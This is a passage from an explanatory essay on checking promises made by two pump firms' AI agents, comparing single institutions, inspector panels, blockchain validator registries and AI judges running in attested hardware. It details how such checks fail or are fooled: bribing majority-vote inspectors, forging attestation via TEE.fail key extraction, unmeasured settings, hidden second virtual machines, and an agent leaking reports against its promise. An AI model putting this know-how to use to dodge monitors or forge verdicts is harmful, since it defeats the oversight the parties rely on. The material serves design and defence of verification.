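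That last problem matters when A and B compute the verdicts between themselves, because one of them could read the result and then refuse to send the final piece. Abraham and colleagues solved it in 2006 by hiding which round is the real one. In each round, the result is genuine with probability α and a dummy otherwise, and the players have to send their pieces before they can tell. A player that holds back its piece ends the procedure for everyone, and has gained something only if that round was genuine. Holding back doesn't pay if

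α ≤ (*u*ₐₗₗ − *u*₀) / (*u*ₘₐₓ − *u*₀),

where *u*ₐₗₗ is what a player gets if everyone learns the result, *u*₀ is what it gets if nobody does, and *u*ₘₐₓ is the best it can hope for by cheating. If the firms value these at 10, 0 and 15, α can be as high as two thirds, and the procedure takes one and a half rounds on average.

The method doesn't check that the inputs are true. Abraham and colleagues give the example of parity, where each player holds a 0 or a 1 and the players want to know whether the number of 1s is odd. A player that lies about its number gives everyone else the wrong answer, but can reverse the result to get the right one. Similarly, B could submit a policy that it doesn't run, and the inspectors would correctly compute a pass for that policy.

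Five parties that jointly run one AI judge share all of its mistakes, including any that someone tricks it into making. A language model with 8 billion parameters also does roughly 8 billion multiplications for every word it reads, and the parties would have to do each one on hidden numbers. Joint computation is far better suited to small calculations, such as checking a list of permitted data flows or counting secret ballots.

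### Registries of inspectors for hire

Some of the tools for hiring inspectors already exist on blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together. *ERC-8004*, a proposed Ethereum standard for agents that deal with strangers, defines one registry for agents' identities, one for feedback about them, and one for validation, where independent validators record their findings. To request a check, an agent's owner names a validator and posts a link to the evidence along with its hash. The validator responds with a number from 0 to 100, which can serve as a pass or fail.

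Only an agent's owner or operator can make the request, so in the pump deal B would pick its own inspector. That arrangement led Gujarat's auditors to pass most of the readings that should have failed. A can look up verdicts from particular validators, so it could insist that B use a panel both firms had drawn at random, and ignore verdicts from anyone else. It should not rely on the registry's average score for an agent, since B could raise it by using friendly validators. A validator can also answer the same request more than once, so A needs to check that a pass hasn't since changed.

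*ERC-8004* leaves rewards and penalties for validators to others. An early draft (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) mentions that the validator could be one trusted agent, a committee in which some minimum number must agree, or a service with money at stake. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes another proposal, ERC-8033, for a council of agents that put up money and vote by "commit and reveal". Each member first publishes a hash of its vote and reveals the vote only after everyone has committed. Otherwise, the last voter in a two–two tie would know that it held the deciding vote and could sell it. Only 2 of the 13 agent standards the paper examines had reached final status.

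*Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, since updated with data up to 1 September 2026) counted 530,266 identities that agents' owners had registered under ERC-8004 on 16 blockchains. The feedback registry had 505,567 entries from only 21,872 addresses, and a single address had written all the feedback on one chain. The paper measured the identity and feedback registries because they were the ones with activity to measure, which suggests that hardly anyone is using the validation registry yet.

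Anyone can register, so these counts are weak evidence of how many separate parties exist. On one chain, 54 addresses had registered about 33 agents each, while on others hundreds of thousands of addresses had registered roughly one each, a pattern the researchers associate with people using throwaway accounts to collect free tokens. A panel of five validators could also be one person with five accounts, which would raise the 0.9% to 10%. Shen and colleagues recommend making identities expensive, for instance by requiring a bond. For a single deal, the pump firms could hire five organisations whose owners they know.

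In the public discussion thread for the *ERC-8004* standard, a developer describes a system that needs no majority. A worker posts a bond with its result, and anyone who disagrees can challenge the result by posting their own bond. The two sides then narrow their disagreement to a single step of the computation, in 11 rounds for a computation of 4 billion steps. A program checks that step, and the winner receives the loser's bond.

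With this procedure, one honest challenger is enough to catch a false result, however many others are dishonest. But a challenger has to be able to rerun the computation, which requires B's policy, and B won't give that to strangers. The procedure would also confirm only that the AI judge produced the reported verdict, not that the verdict was correct.

### Paying inspectors to agree

If nobody knows the right answer, a tempting rule is to pay every panel member who voted with the majority. Inspectors who expect the others to be truthful will then be truthful too. SchellingCoin, a blockchain voting scheme of this type, is named after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people settle on an obvious answer without talking to one another.

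*The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes how an attacker can take over such a vote without paying anything, an idea Buterin credits to Andrew Miller. Suppose B's policy breaks the promise, and each inspector earns 1 for voting with the majority. B publicly commits to pay 1.1 to any inspector that votes to pass, but only if the majority votes to fail. The table shows one inspector's earnings.

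| | It votes fail | It votes pass |
|---|---|---|
| **Most others vote fail** | 1 | 1.1 |
| **Most others vote pass** | 0 | 1 |

Each inspector earns more by voting to pass, whatever the others do. If all five care only about money, they all vote to pass, and B owes them nothing because the majority didn't vote to fail.

Requiring deposits from inspectors adds little to the cost of the attack. If an inspector in the minority also loses a deposit of 20, B has to promise 21.1 instead of 1.1. It would owe at most 42.2, if two inspectors voted to pass and three to fail. That is far more than a pass is worth, but B expects to pay nothing. It only has to lock up the money so that the inspectors believe the promise, which costs about 0.04 for a week at 5% a year. Buterin accepts that the attack still works against deposits, but argues that deposits may be enough if nobody can raise the sum required.

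He also considers letting a later vote decide who was right in an earlier one, so that an attacker would have to corrupt every later round. But an attacker who actually pays for one distant round gives voters in all the earlier rounds a reason to go along with the attack. Buterin (2015), in *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff*, makes the more general point that many such schemes hold against colluding groups up to a certain size, beyond which the attack costs nothing.

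The pump firms can avoid the problem by basing each inspector's pay on a separate body's recheck instead of on agreement with the others. An inspector that expects the others to pass B's policy then earns 1 by failing it and nothing by passing it, so B's promise no longer makes passing the better choice in every case. B would have to actually pay the inspectors to get its policy passed. The firms then need to trust the body that does the recheck, but it can look at a few verdicts slowly and in secret.

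Adding inspectors can also make bribery cheaper. Newman's *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* shows this for blockchains, where a successful attack hurts all the miners who maintain the ledger, but each small miner bears little of the damage and has little effect on whether the attack succeeds. Suppose a scandal would cost the inspection business 100. A sole inspector would lose all 100, but one of 101 equal inspectors would lose only about 1. If the others are equally likely to vote either way, a single vote decides the result about 8% of the time, so the expected loss from selling it is about 0.08. B could buy a majority of 51 for about 4. A small panel is therefore safer than a large one if each of its members has much more to lose.

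*Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) presents contracts that automatically pay Ethereum's validators, the operators who vote on its ledger, to misbehave. The paper puts the best bribe for persuading a validator to leave at 9.23 ETH, or about $34,000. Another of the contracts buys influence over the random numbers that Ethereum generates. That should worry firms that want to draw their inspectors at random, and it is a good reason for A and B to generate the random number themselves, as they would if they built an inspector together.

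Votes backed by money sometimes go wrong. In March 2025 the prediction market Polymarket settled a bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. Holders of a token called UMA vote on Polymarket's disputed results, and they voted yes although the two countries had not signed a deal. Critics blamed one large holder, who they said had cast about a quarter of the votes. Polymarket acknowledged that its users had not expected the result, but refused to give refunds.

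The voters in that case could at least read the news, but token holders cannot see B's policy. This kind of vote is therefore better suited to deciding afterwards whether a breach took place, once A has evidence it can make public.

### Inspectors who profit from what they see

An inspector can profit from its position without ever selling a verdict. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) draws its examples from blockchains, where whoever assembles the next batch of transactions sees them before they take effect. That operator can put its own trade just before or after a customer's and profit from the difference in price. This takes money from the people who rely on the operator, even though it follows every rule for recording transactions.

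An inspector of the pump firms would know before anyone else that the deal was going ahead. It could sell this news to firm C, or use what it had learned about B's pricing to advise another client. Dividing the inspection among five parties gives all five that chance. The firms can reduce the temptation by releasing all the verdicts at a fixed moment and barring inspectors from working for competitors for some time afterwards.

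Sun and colleagues also consider agents that need to know each other's internal parameters but won't reveal them, and therefore rely on a mediator to vouch for the parameters. They argue that the mediator can take a bribe to misreport them without risk, because no single agent has the evidence to expose it. A panel improves on this because the other inspectors have examined the same policy and can contradict a false report. However, Sun and colleagues warn that agents can create false identities more easily than people can.

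Some commitments are guaranteed by cryptography, while others rely on monitoring and punishment. Most working systems use monitoring and punishment because it is cheaper, but this approach fails when a rare opportunity is worth far more than the penalty. Reported incidents have cost $20 million. A panel with fixed bonds has the same weakness for the pump firms.

### Trusting through a common acquaintance

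A and B may not need a panel if they both already trust the same third agent. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* describes two agents that can't read each other but can each read a third, perhaps because one shares many components with it and the other has a long history with it. The two can then make credible promises through the third agent. The paper extends the idea to longer networks, in which agents sell one another their assessments and nobody has to build a central inspector.

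Suppose firm V supplies valves to both pump makers, and its agent has worked with both of theirs for years. If A is 90% sure it can trust V's word, and V is 90% sure of B, A can be about 81% sure of B. A third link lowers this to 73% and a fourth to 66%, just below the two thirds that A needs. These figures leave out A's other doubts, which lower its confidence in B through V's two links to about 59% at best. So V would also have to know enough about B's systems to settle some of those doubts.

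If each chain is sound 81% of the time, adding a second, independent chain through an unrelated supplier raises the chance that at least one is sound to 96%. But the chains may share a link that A can't see, which would be another source of common-mode failure. For instance, both suppliers may rely on the same credit agency for information about B.

V will also want payment. The essay mentions the Myerson value, a formula that divides a joint gain according to what each party contributes, counting only groups whose members can communicate. The pump deal creates a total gain of 20 and requires A, B and V to all take part, so the formula gives each of them about 6.7. V would then earn a third of the gain if it vouched for B and nothing if it reported that B couldn't be trusted. A flat fee would remove this incentive to vouch for B, but V would still have an interest in keeping B as a customer.

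The essay describes the step from this sketch to practice as shaky, because which links exist depends mostly on how the agents came about. Developers could create some links on purpose, for example by building agents from common components. Those components would make the agents easier for one another to read, but would also give them the same blind spots.

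## Running the inspector in attested hardware

A and B could also run an all-software inspector in a chip's TEE, as the auditor in a box and the Trusted Model Environment do. The firms then don't have to trust the machine's operator, provided that the chip's signed statement of what it has loaded is true and the software works as intended.

### How A checks the machine

*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes the parts of attestation. The technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published the post, which gives Gloria Z's own views. In the pump deal, attestation would take six steps.

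1. At the factory, the chip's vendor fuses a secret key into the chip. The chip uses this key to certify a second one, the attestation key, with which it signs statements.
2. When the machine starts, the chip hashes each piece of software before running it and folds the hash into a running value, *m*ₙ = H(*m*ₙ₋₁, *s*ₙ), where *s*ₙ is the *n*th piece and H is the hash function. The last value is the measurement. Changing any piece, or the order of the pieces, changes the measurement.
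3. A sends the machine a fresh random number.
4. The chip signs a statement containing the measurement, the versions of its firmware (the built-in software that runs beneath everything else), A's number, and a public key that the inspector has just created.
5. A follows a chain of key certificates from the attestation key up to the vendor's root key, whose public half the vendor publishes. A then compares the measurement with the one it worked out for the agreed inspector, and the firmware versions with a list of versions known to be faulty.
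6. B makes the same checks with its own random number. Only then does it send its policy, encrypted with the inspector's public key.

Without the random number, the operator could replay a statement made before it changed the software. A also needs the key certificates, because otherwise it would know only that some key had signed a hash.

Checking the inspector takes more steps if it uses an AI judge, because the judge usually runs on graphics processors (GPUs) attached to the main processor. Nvidia's recent GPUs have their own keys and sign their own statements. The inspector's start-up program has to fetch those statements and stop if one is wrong. Gloria Z notes that the largest models don't fit in a single TEE, so A may have to check several devices and the encrypted links between them.

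### What a valid statement leaves open

If every check succeeds, A knows that a genuine chip loaded the agreed inspector, but not that the inspector works well. An inspector whose prompt doesn't cover backups will miss B's nightly backup script, however secure the chip is.

A also has to connect the measurement to source code it can read, because the firms reviewed the source code but the chip measures the compiled program. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. In that case, A and B can each compile the source and compare measurements. Gloria Z says that full reproducibility is not the norm. Developers often rely on a build service such as GitHub Actions to vouch for the result, so A has to trust that service too.

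The measurement can also be incomplete. Suppose the inspector has a developer setting that skips any file over one megabyte, and the chip doesn't measure settings. The operator could switch it on, B could hide the leak in a large file, and A would still see the measurement it expected. The security firm Trail of Bits stressed this kind of gap in its audit of WhatsApp's private AI system. Gloria Z considers such gaps perhaps the most likely way for attestation to fail, since an attacker doesn't have to break any cryptography. The firms must also measure the judge's weights carefully. If they hash the weights as one long list without recording how the numbers are arranged into layers, two models that behave differently could share a fingerprint.

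A measurement taken at start-up gives little assurance that the inspector remains unaltered, because somebody may later exploit a flaw in the operating system to change it. Companies that sell private AI services reduce this risk by removing whatever the system doesn't need, including remote login and the means to install new software. One of them, Tinfoil, also starts each machine with a small program that enforces a measured settings file before anything else runs.

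The statement also doesn't show that the inspector is the only thing running. The operator can start a second protected virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) on the same hardware, and neither machine has access to the other's contents. Gloria Z calls this a "gaping hole" in plans to police data centres by attestation. If a centre with 10,000 GPUs secretly diverted 1% of its capacity, the diverted chips would take about 100 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty.

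For the pump firms, the damage a second program can do depends on what they attest. If it runs beside the inspector, it can do little, because B encrypted its policy for the inspector alone, but if it runs beside B's agent, it reopens the completeness gap, which only a gate on the reports can close. Attestation is therefore much better evidence about the inspector than about B's agent.

A's random number doesn't show how many attempts were made either, so the agreed software should record each run on an outside ledger, like the one the auditor in a box uses, before it releases a verdict.

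### Whom the firms now trust

The firms no longer rely on the operator's honesty, but they have taken on a list of strangers.

| Party | What A relies on | What a failure allows |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | The isolation works as the designer describes it | Other software reads or alters the inspector |
| Factory | The factory built that design and nothing else | A hidden circuit leaks keys or policies |
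| Key holder | Only genuine chips have certified keys | Somebody signs false statements without owning a chip |
| Firmware writers | The chip's own software measures truthfully | A bad update changes what the chip reports |
| Anyone who can touch the machine | Nobody attaches equipment to it | An attacker extracts keys and then forges statements |

Gloria Z finds the key holder the hardest of these to accept. Intel, AMD and Nvidia each run the authority that certifies keys for their own chips. Anyone with a chip's key, or with the power to certify a new one, could in principle forge a statement for any measurement, and it would pass all of A's checks because the signature would be real.

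Intel probably doesn't care which pump maker wins, and it would risk a large business by cheating for one of them, so the pump firms can reasonably accept the risk that it will. Two rival governments can't accept that risk, because either might suspect that the other could order a vendor on its territory to sign something false. Crypto AG's customers similarly couldn't tell from their machines who controlled the company. Gloria Z says that relying only on vendors based in one country would probably be unacceptable in a treaty.

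The firms could require matching statements from chips by two different vendors. If each vendor's keys have an independent 2% chance of being compromised, the chance that both are compromised is 0.04%. The firms could also use chips with a physical unclonable function, which derives a chip's identity from tiny accidental differences in its manufacture, so the vendor doesn't have to choose and store the key.

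The main complaint in the post is that outsiders can't audit the hardware. Giving an auditor access to a vendor's factory wouldn't solve this, because everyone else would have to trust the auditor. Gloria Z is somewhat hopeful about open chip designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, some of which are already in commercial products, and argues that most of the known weaknesses are fixable. That seems fair for designs, which thousands of people could read. But outsiders still can't see inside the factories, as Gloria Z concedes, and A can't tell from a published design what is inside the chip that judged B.

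### The attacks of 2025

A firmware flaw that came to light in February 2025 allowed an attacker to load malicious microcode, the lowest layer of a processor's own instructions, on a machine that used SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for protecting whole virtual machines. According to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, Google found that AMD's processors used an insecure hash when checking signatures on microcode. Vendors can usually repair firmware, and the signed statement lists the version, so A can refuse any machine that hasn't installed the repair. A must keep its list of accepted versions current, because an old version becomes unsafe once somebody publishes a flaw in it.

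Attacks that need physical access are harder to deal with. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published one called TEE.fail. The Hacker News (2025) reports that they extracted cryptographic keys from SEV-SNP and from TDX, Intel's equivalent. In some cases they obtained secret attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted. They then used extracted keys to defeat Nvidia's GPU protection, so that an AI workload could run without any TEE.

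The equipment for the TEE.fail attack costs under $1,000, according to SecurityWeek. Two attacks published a few weeks earlier, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on older DDR4 memory, whereas TEE.fail works on DDR5 and so affects the newest Intel and AMD products. Both companies published advisories, but SC Media reports that neither intends to issue mitigations.

Their position makes some sense because, as Gloria Z explains, chip makers originally designed TEEs to resist hostile software, such as an administrator with full control of the operating system. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford-led study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, adds that Nvidia doesn't intend the protection on its Hopper GPUs to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. So A shouldn't count on a patch. Asking for chips from two vendors won't help much either, because the same attack worked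 on both Intel and AMD.

Suppose B hosts the inspector on its own server, and one unit in the payoff table is worth $10,000. A guaranteed pass is then worth up to 5.5 units, or $55,000, to B. With less than $1,000 in parts and someone with the skill, B could extract the attestation key and sign a statement that the agreed inspector had passed B's policy. So a statement from a machine in B's building gives A little more assurance than B's word. If A hosts the machine instead, A could use the same kind of access to read B's policy.

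A third party has to host the inspector, and A then has to trust that party's staff. If a good inspector passes 5% of cheating policies and a cheating B can forge a pass with probability *x*, the false-pass rate is 0.05 + 0.95*x*. That stays under A's 9% limit only if *x* is below about 4%.

### How much value the hardware can protect

Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) accept in *NDAI* that TEEs sometimes fail, and ask how valuable a secret they can still protect. The secret in their model is an invention. An investor won't pay for an idea without seeing it, but an inventor who shows it may never be paid. So each side sends an AI agent into a TEE, where the inventor's agent can reveal everything. If the agents agree on a price, the system releases the idea and the payment together. Otherwise it deletes everything.

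To avoid depending on one machine, the inventor splits the secret among several providers, so that any *k* of them can reconstruct it and a smaller group learns nothing. If *k* providers collude to steal a secret worth ω, each gains ω/*k* unless somebody detects them, in which case each loses *C*. Collusion doesn't pay if

(1 − *p*ₖ) × ω/*k* ≤ *p*ₖ × *C*,

where *p*ₖ is the chance of detection. This is nearly the rule for bribing an inspector, except that the thieves keep nothing if somebody catches them. Rearranged, it caps the value of the secret:

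ω ≤ *k* × *C* × *p*ₖ / (1 − *p*ₖ).

In the worked example, any three of the five providers can reconstruct the secret. A breach by one provider has a 0.5% chance of detection. Stephenson and colleagues assume that bigger conspiracies are much easier to detect, with three conspirators facing nine times as many chances of exposure as one. The chance of detecting three conspirators is then *p*₃ = 1 − 0.995⁹, or about 4.4%, which gives a cap of 0.138*C*.

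Stephenson and colleagues estimate *C* from what a provider would lose if customers stopped trusting it. Industry revenue of $15 billion a year, at a 25% profit margin and a 10% discount rate, is worth $37.5 billion today, or $7.5 billion for each of the five providers. The cap is then about $1.03 billion. They call their assumptions "somewhat ad hoc", and the figure is very sensitive to them.

| Arrangement, with *C* = $7.5 billion | Chance of detection | Most valuable secret it can protect |
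|---|---|---|
| One provider | 0.5% | $38 million |
| Three of five must collude, three chances of exposure | 1.5% | $341 million |
| Three of five must collude, nine chances of exposure | 4.4% | $1.03 billion |

Any of these would be enough for the pump firms if the only possible thief were a company with $7.5 billion to lose. But one person with access to the server can carry out TEE.fail. A technician who has a 0.5% chance of being caught, and would lose $500,000 in future pay if caught, is deterred only from thefts worth up to about $2,500. B would pay up to $55,000. If cameras and a second person in the room raised the chance of detection to 10%, the technician would be deterred from thefts worth up to about $55,600, slightly more than B would pay.

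Stephenson and colleagues suggest adding "proof of cloud" as a defence against physical access. A would then know that the machine sits in a large provider's data centre and not in B's server room, but would learn nothing about the technician.

The cap is also for a single secret and a single breach. If the same five providers hold a thousand firms' policies and one conspiracy would expose them all, the cap applies to the policies' combined value, which leaves about $1 million for each. Firms should ask how much else the hardware protects, just as they would ask how many other deals an inspector's bond covers.

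In the model, an inventor whose invention is worth more than the cap reveals only part of it, and both sides still do better than with no deal. Inspection doesn't allow this, because if B holds back the most valuable part of its policy, the breach may be in that part. A firm whose agent is too valuable to trust to the hardware would do better to submit its permissions and the gate's code, which are worth far less to a rival, and to make only commitments that can be verified from them.

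### Devices that host and visitor must both trust

Arms inspectors have struggled for decades with hardware that neither side can take on trust. A visiting inspector wants to confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead, but the radiation measurement needed to do so also reveals secrets of the design. So the measuring device has to work like a commitment inspector, taking in the full measurement and showing only yes or no. The host must be sure that the device doesn't record or transmit anything else, and the visitor must be sure that the host can't make it show "yes" for a fake.

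Cankaya's 2026 working draft from MIRI, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes two of these devices. CIVET runs software that the two sides developed together, on simple hardware that both can inspect. TRIS uses custom hardware that performs one operation on a compressed radiation spectrum. Cankaya writes that researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and failed at anything more complex than extremely minimal chips.

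Testing samples gives limited protection against tampering because opening a box may not reveal it. Suppose the firms buy ten supposedly identical boxes, open nine at random and use the tenth. If opening a box always revealed tampering, a supplier that tampered with one box would have a nine in ten chance of being caught. But Harack and colleagues know of no way to image the tens of billions of transistors in an advanced chip without destroying it, or to prove that two chips are identical. Cankaya cites an experiment in which researchers altered a chip without adding any circuits, and the change was nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope.

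Harack and colleagues say that people can reliably image old, single-layer chips with much larger features, and that rivals might manufacture such chips together. This suggests a way to divide the pump firms' inspection. An old chip that both firms had examined could run the short program that checks a certificate about B's permitted data flows, but an AI judge with billions of weights needs the kind of chip that nobody can examine.

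### Guarding the building as well as the chip

Harack and colleagues propose monitoring advanced chips with inspectors and sensors. The owner of the machines and the party checking them would first review and test the code together. Inspectors from both sides would watch the installation, and the machines would then run under cameras and other sensors, with controls on who goes in and out. Inspectors would return when somebody replaces a part, when one side demands a visit, and sometimes at random. Remote attestation would confirm that the machines were still running the reviewed code.

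Each side would keep some of its test data secret so that the other couldn't prepare for it. The most sensitive computations would run in a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together.

The sensors also create a risk, because readings of a GPU's power use taken 1,000 times a second can leak the data it is processing, even when a TEE protects it. Averages over longer periods are much safer and still show roughly how hard the chip is working. Harack and colleagues also propose having the chips answer coded messages every few seconds, to make tampering difficult to hide. But AI chips break down often, so a missing answer is only weak evidence of tampering.

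This arrangement makes it much harder to attack the server in person, because TEE.fail requires someone to open the machine and both sides would be watching the room. Harack and colleagues warn that a capable state might still find flaws in the chips that let it steal data or corrupt a result. They think a system for checking compliance with rules on data-centre computing is possible within a few years, given serious effort. A jointly guarded building would be far too expensive for two pump makers, but they could rent space in an existing one.

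### Three computers instead of one trusted chip

Cankaya would drop the shared chip. The draft concerns states that completely distrust each other's hardware, and its rule is that each side should need to trust only its own computer. The sealed room for evaluating evidence would contain three small clusters with different hardware and software, one supplied by each side and one by a third party. Each cluster would run the same computation on the same inputs, and a result would leave the room only if all three agreed.

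In the pump deal, A's computer would read B's whole policy inside that room, but B would control what leaves. B sees everything that A's computer tries to send out and checks it against its own computer's output. B's equipment then re-sends the signal at intervals B chooses, so that A can't hide a message in the timing or in the light itself. A's computer gets back a copy of what B sent on, so that it can check whether B altered it.

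The only parts both sides must trust are analogue, such as fibre splitters, which divide a beam of light between two glass strands, and links that carry signals in only one direction. They contain no logic to tamper with, and either side can examine them under a microscope.

A then needs only its own computer to work correctly, because no pass is released unless that computer agrees. B likewise needs to rely only on its own computer to keep its secrets. With only two computers, a disagreement would show that something was wrong but not where, and a third makes the fault easier to locate.

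This arrangement protects against rigged hardware but not against an AI model that judges poorly. The three computers must produce identical answers, so they have to run the same model on the same files and will all make the same mistakes. Getting identical answers is hard because the order in which a chip adds up long lists of numbers affects the rounding. Cankaya's solution is to record the details that determine the order, such as how many requests the chip handled at once. This also means that rerunning the same files after a breakdown can't give B a different verdict.

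A could still leak a little information by making its computer disagree on purpose, which reveals one bit each time. Cankaya proposes that the parties investigate if unexplained faults exceed a set limit. With a limit of two a year, stealing a 256-bit access key this way would take 128 years. A software error or a stray cosmic ray can also cause a disagreement, so the parties need to agree beforehand on how to tell accidental disagreements from deliberate ones. The draft does not specify a procedure for this.

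The design also covers traffic beyond the day of the inspection. Simple devices on B's network cables would hash everything that enters or leaves the monitored machines. A would receive only the hashes, and B would keep the data. Later, A could pick hashes at random, and B would have to bring the matching data into the sealed room for checking. If 300 random checks find no violations, A can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the traffic breaks the rules.

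Random checks work well against a state that wants to train a forbidden model, since it would have to cheat on a large scale. But a leak of fault reports can be tiny. If B's agent sends 10,000 messages a month and one of them passes a valuable report to sales, 300 random checks have a 3% chance of finding it. Breaking the promise gains B an extra 5, so a 3% chance deters B only if it would lose more than about 167 by getting caught. The firms would do better to check every message that carries one of A's reports and randomly check the rest.

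To detect a second program hiding on B's machines, A could fill their free memory with random data and then ask timed questions about it. A machine that had kept some memory for other work would have to fetch the missing data from somewhere slower. Cankaya treats this check as optional and knows of no demonstration that timing can distinguish one server's memory from another's across a network.

Nobody has built the whole system. Cankaya lists unsolved problems, including how to install and power the equipment securely and how to raise an alarm that the other side can't suppress. An attacker could also rehearse in private on a replica of the room. Cost is the more immediate obstacle for the pump firms. Cankaya wants the checking equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, which is realistic for a data centre full of GPUs. At $10,000 a unit, the pump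 deal creates a total gain of $200,000, and three independent computers in a guarded room could easily cost that much.

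## Choosing between one institution, several inspectors and hardware

The pump firms can hire one institution, send each policy to several inspectors, or run an AI judge in attested hardware. The table's example of several inspectors is a panel of five that decides by majority.

| | One institution | Five inspectors | AI judge in attested hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be honest | The institution and the staff on the case | Any three of the five | The chip's designer, factory and key holder, anyone who can touch the machine, and whoever vetted the judge |
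| What one corrupt insider can do | Change the verdict or copy the policy | Cast one vote of five, or copy the policy | Extract a key and forge any verdict |
| Cost and delay | One fee, and days or weeks of work | Five fees, and as long as the slowest member takes | Expensive to set up, then minutes and little money per run |
| Whether anyone notices a failure | Often, if somebody rechecks verdicts | Often, because members disagree, unless they share the mistake | Rarely, because a forged statement looks genuine |
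| Who can repair it | A court, a regulator, or the firms by hiring another | The firms, by replacing one member | The chip maker for firmware, and perhaps nobody for physical attacks |
| Vague commitments | It can judge them and give reasons | It can judge them, but members may read the words differently | The hardware adds nothing to the AI's judgement |

### The best case for each

The firms can hold an institution to account in ordinary ways, by suing it, replacing it or asking for its reasons. If B doesn't pass the inspection, the institution can tell B privately that it objects to the nightly backup script, and B can delete the script. The institution can also decide what using the reports "only for safety" means and defend that reading in court.

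An institution can automate some of its work. In Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, an AI settles disputes first. A party that disagrees can pay a small fee for a deeper automated review or a larger one for human auditors, and can finally go to court. Forethought also suggests that an AI auditor should report whether it had good access to the data and whether anyone tried to distort its conclusions. This would reveal slightly more than a pass alone, but it would help A decide how much to trust the pass.

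A regulator can also shut an institution down. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2024) charged the audit firm BF Borgers with failing to meet auditing standards in work that went into more than 1,500 company filings. Without admitting or denying the findings, the firm and its owner agreed to pay $14 million and accept permanent suspensions. The fines come to at most about $9,300 per filing, so losing all future work was probably the heavier penalty.

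With a panel, B can't get a policy passed by winning over one person. The firms can also see from a four-to-one vote that a policy deserves another look. If one member turns out to be careless, the other four can carry on while the firms find a replacement.

Hardware is fast and keeps the policy away from the inspector's staff. An AI judge can repeat the check every time B's engineers update the agent, which could be every day. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute used the approach, known as confidential computing, in a pilot of private safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that builds privacy software. Each party can read the program before it submits any data.

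Xia and colleagues scored three other ways to show that a judge ran as agreed, rating each from 1 to 5 for maturity and for the strength of its guarantee. TEEs got 5 for maturity and 2 for strength, while zero-knowledge proofs got 2 for maturity and 5 for strength. Letting anyone challenge a result within a set period got 3 for both. Zero-knowledge proofs require no trusted party, but one system takes 150 seconds per token (roughly a word) for a model with 8 billion parameters. At that rate, a judge that wrote 1,000 tokens before reaching a verdict would need about 42 hours of proving. Xia and colleagues worry that the industry is settling on TEEs, which have the weakest guarantee of the three, because they are ready to use.

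### Trust in series and in parallel

Two safeguards are in series if a fault in either one ruins the result. They are in parallel if a cheat has to beat both. Suppose an AI judge has a 5% false-pass rate and runs on hardware that someone has compromised with probability 2%. If either fault lets B's cheating policy through, the failure rate is

1 − 0.95 × 0.98 = 6.9%.

If B instead had to fool two independent routes, one with a 5% failure rate and the other with 2%, it would succeed only

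0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1%

of the time. Putting the judge in a TEE therefore doesn't make its verdicts any more accurate. It is still worthwhile if the alternative is an operator who has more than a 2% chance of tampering with the verdict.

As with a panel, requiring a policy to pass both routes blocks more honest policies, about 9.8% if each route independently fails 5% of them by mistake. A 1% chance that both routes fail from a shared cause would raise the failure rate from 0.1% to about 1.1%.

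| Combination | Kind | Why |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge inside a TEE | Series | A broken chip can forge the verdict of a perfect judge |
| Two institutions that must both pass B | Parallel | B has to fool both, though they may share a blind spot |
| Five inspectors whose judges all run on one server | The votes are parallel, but the server is in series with them | One stolen key can forge all five verdicts |
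| Matching statements from two makers' chips | Parallel against a dishonest maker | One technician may be able to attack both chips |
| An inspector's pass and a gate that checks every message | Parallel against a leaking agent, series for the wording | The agent has to beat both, but both apply the same sentence |
| A TEE's verdict now and a cryptographic proof of it later | Parallel, but late | The proof can expose a forgery only after the reports have moved |

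A second safeguard is sometimes another point of failure rather than a backup. The trading agent built by Grigor and colleagues uses notarised transcripts for calls that carry secrets and a TEE for public data such as prices. Because each method covers a different part of the agent's work, a fault in either could spoil a trade. To test a combination, A can ask whether a cheat who had beaten one safeguard would still have to beat the other.

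### The pump deal

One institution is enough for the pump firms, A and B. An extra inspector is worth about 0.65 units to the firms together, or $6,500 at $10,000 a unit, which probably won't pay for a serious second examination. The firms should draw the institution at random from an agreed list, pay it a flat fee from a shared account, and have another body recheck one verdict in five. Two employees should have to sign each verdict, and the institution should post a bond of $1 million. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers, and the firms need something like the lowest, a limited audit that typically takes a few weeks.

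The institution should spend much of that time on B's servers instead of B's agent. With a 5% false-pass rate and the more favorable set of A's other doubts, A is 69% sure of B and expects to gain only about $8,000. If a gate and a visit raise A's confidence in both the binding and completeness to 95%, A is 77% sure of B and expects to gain about $32,000. A must still assume that the visit found every copy of A's reports.

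If fail verdicts are final, a firm whose breach the institution has found will pay up to 15 units, or $150,000, for a pass. With rechecks, a false pass has a 19% chance of being discovered. Two employees who would each lose $500,000 in future pay should then refuse any joint offer below $190,000, and the bond deters the institution from accepting offers up to the same amount. This arrangement can therefore support deals with a joint gain of up to about $250,000, slightly more than the pump deal's $200,000.

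### A deal a thousand times larger

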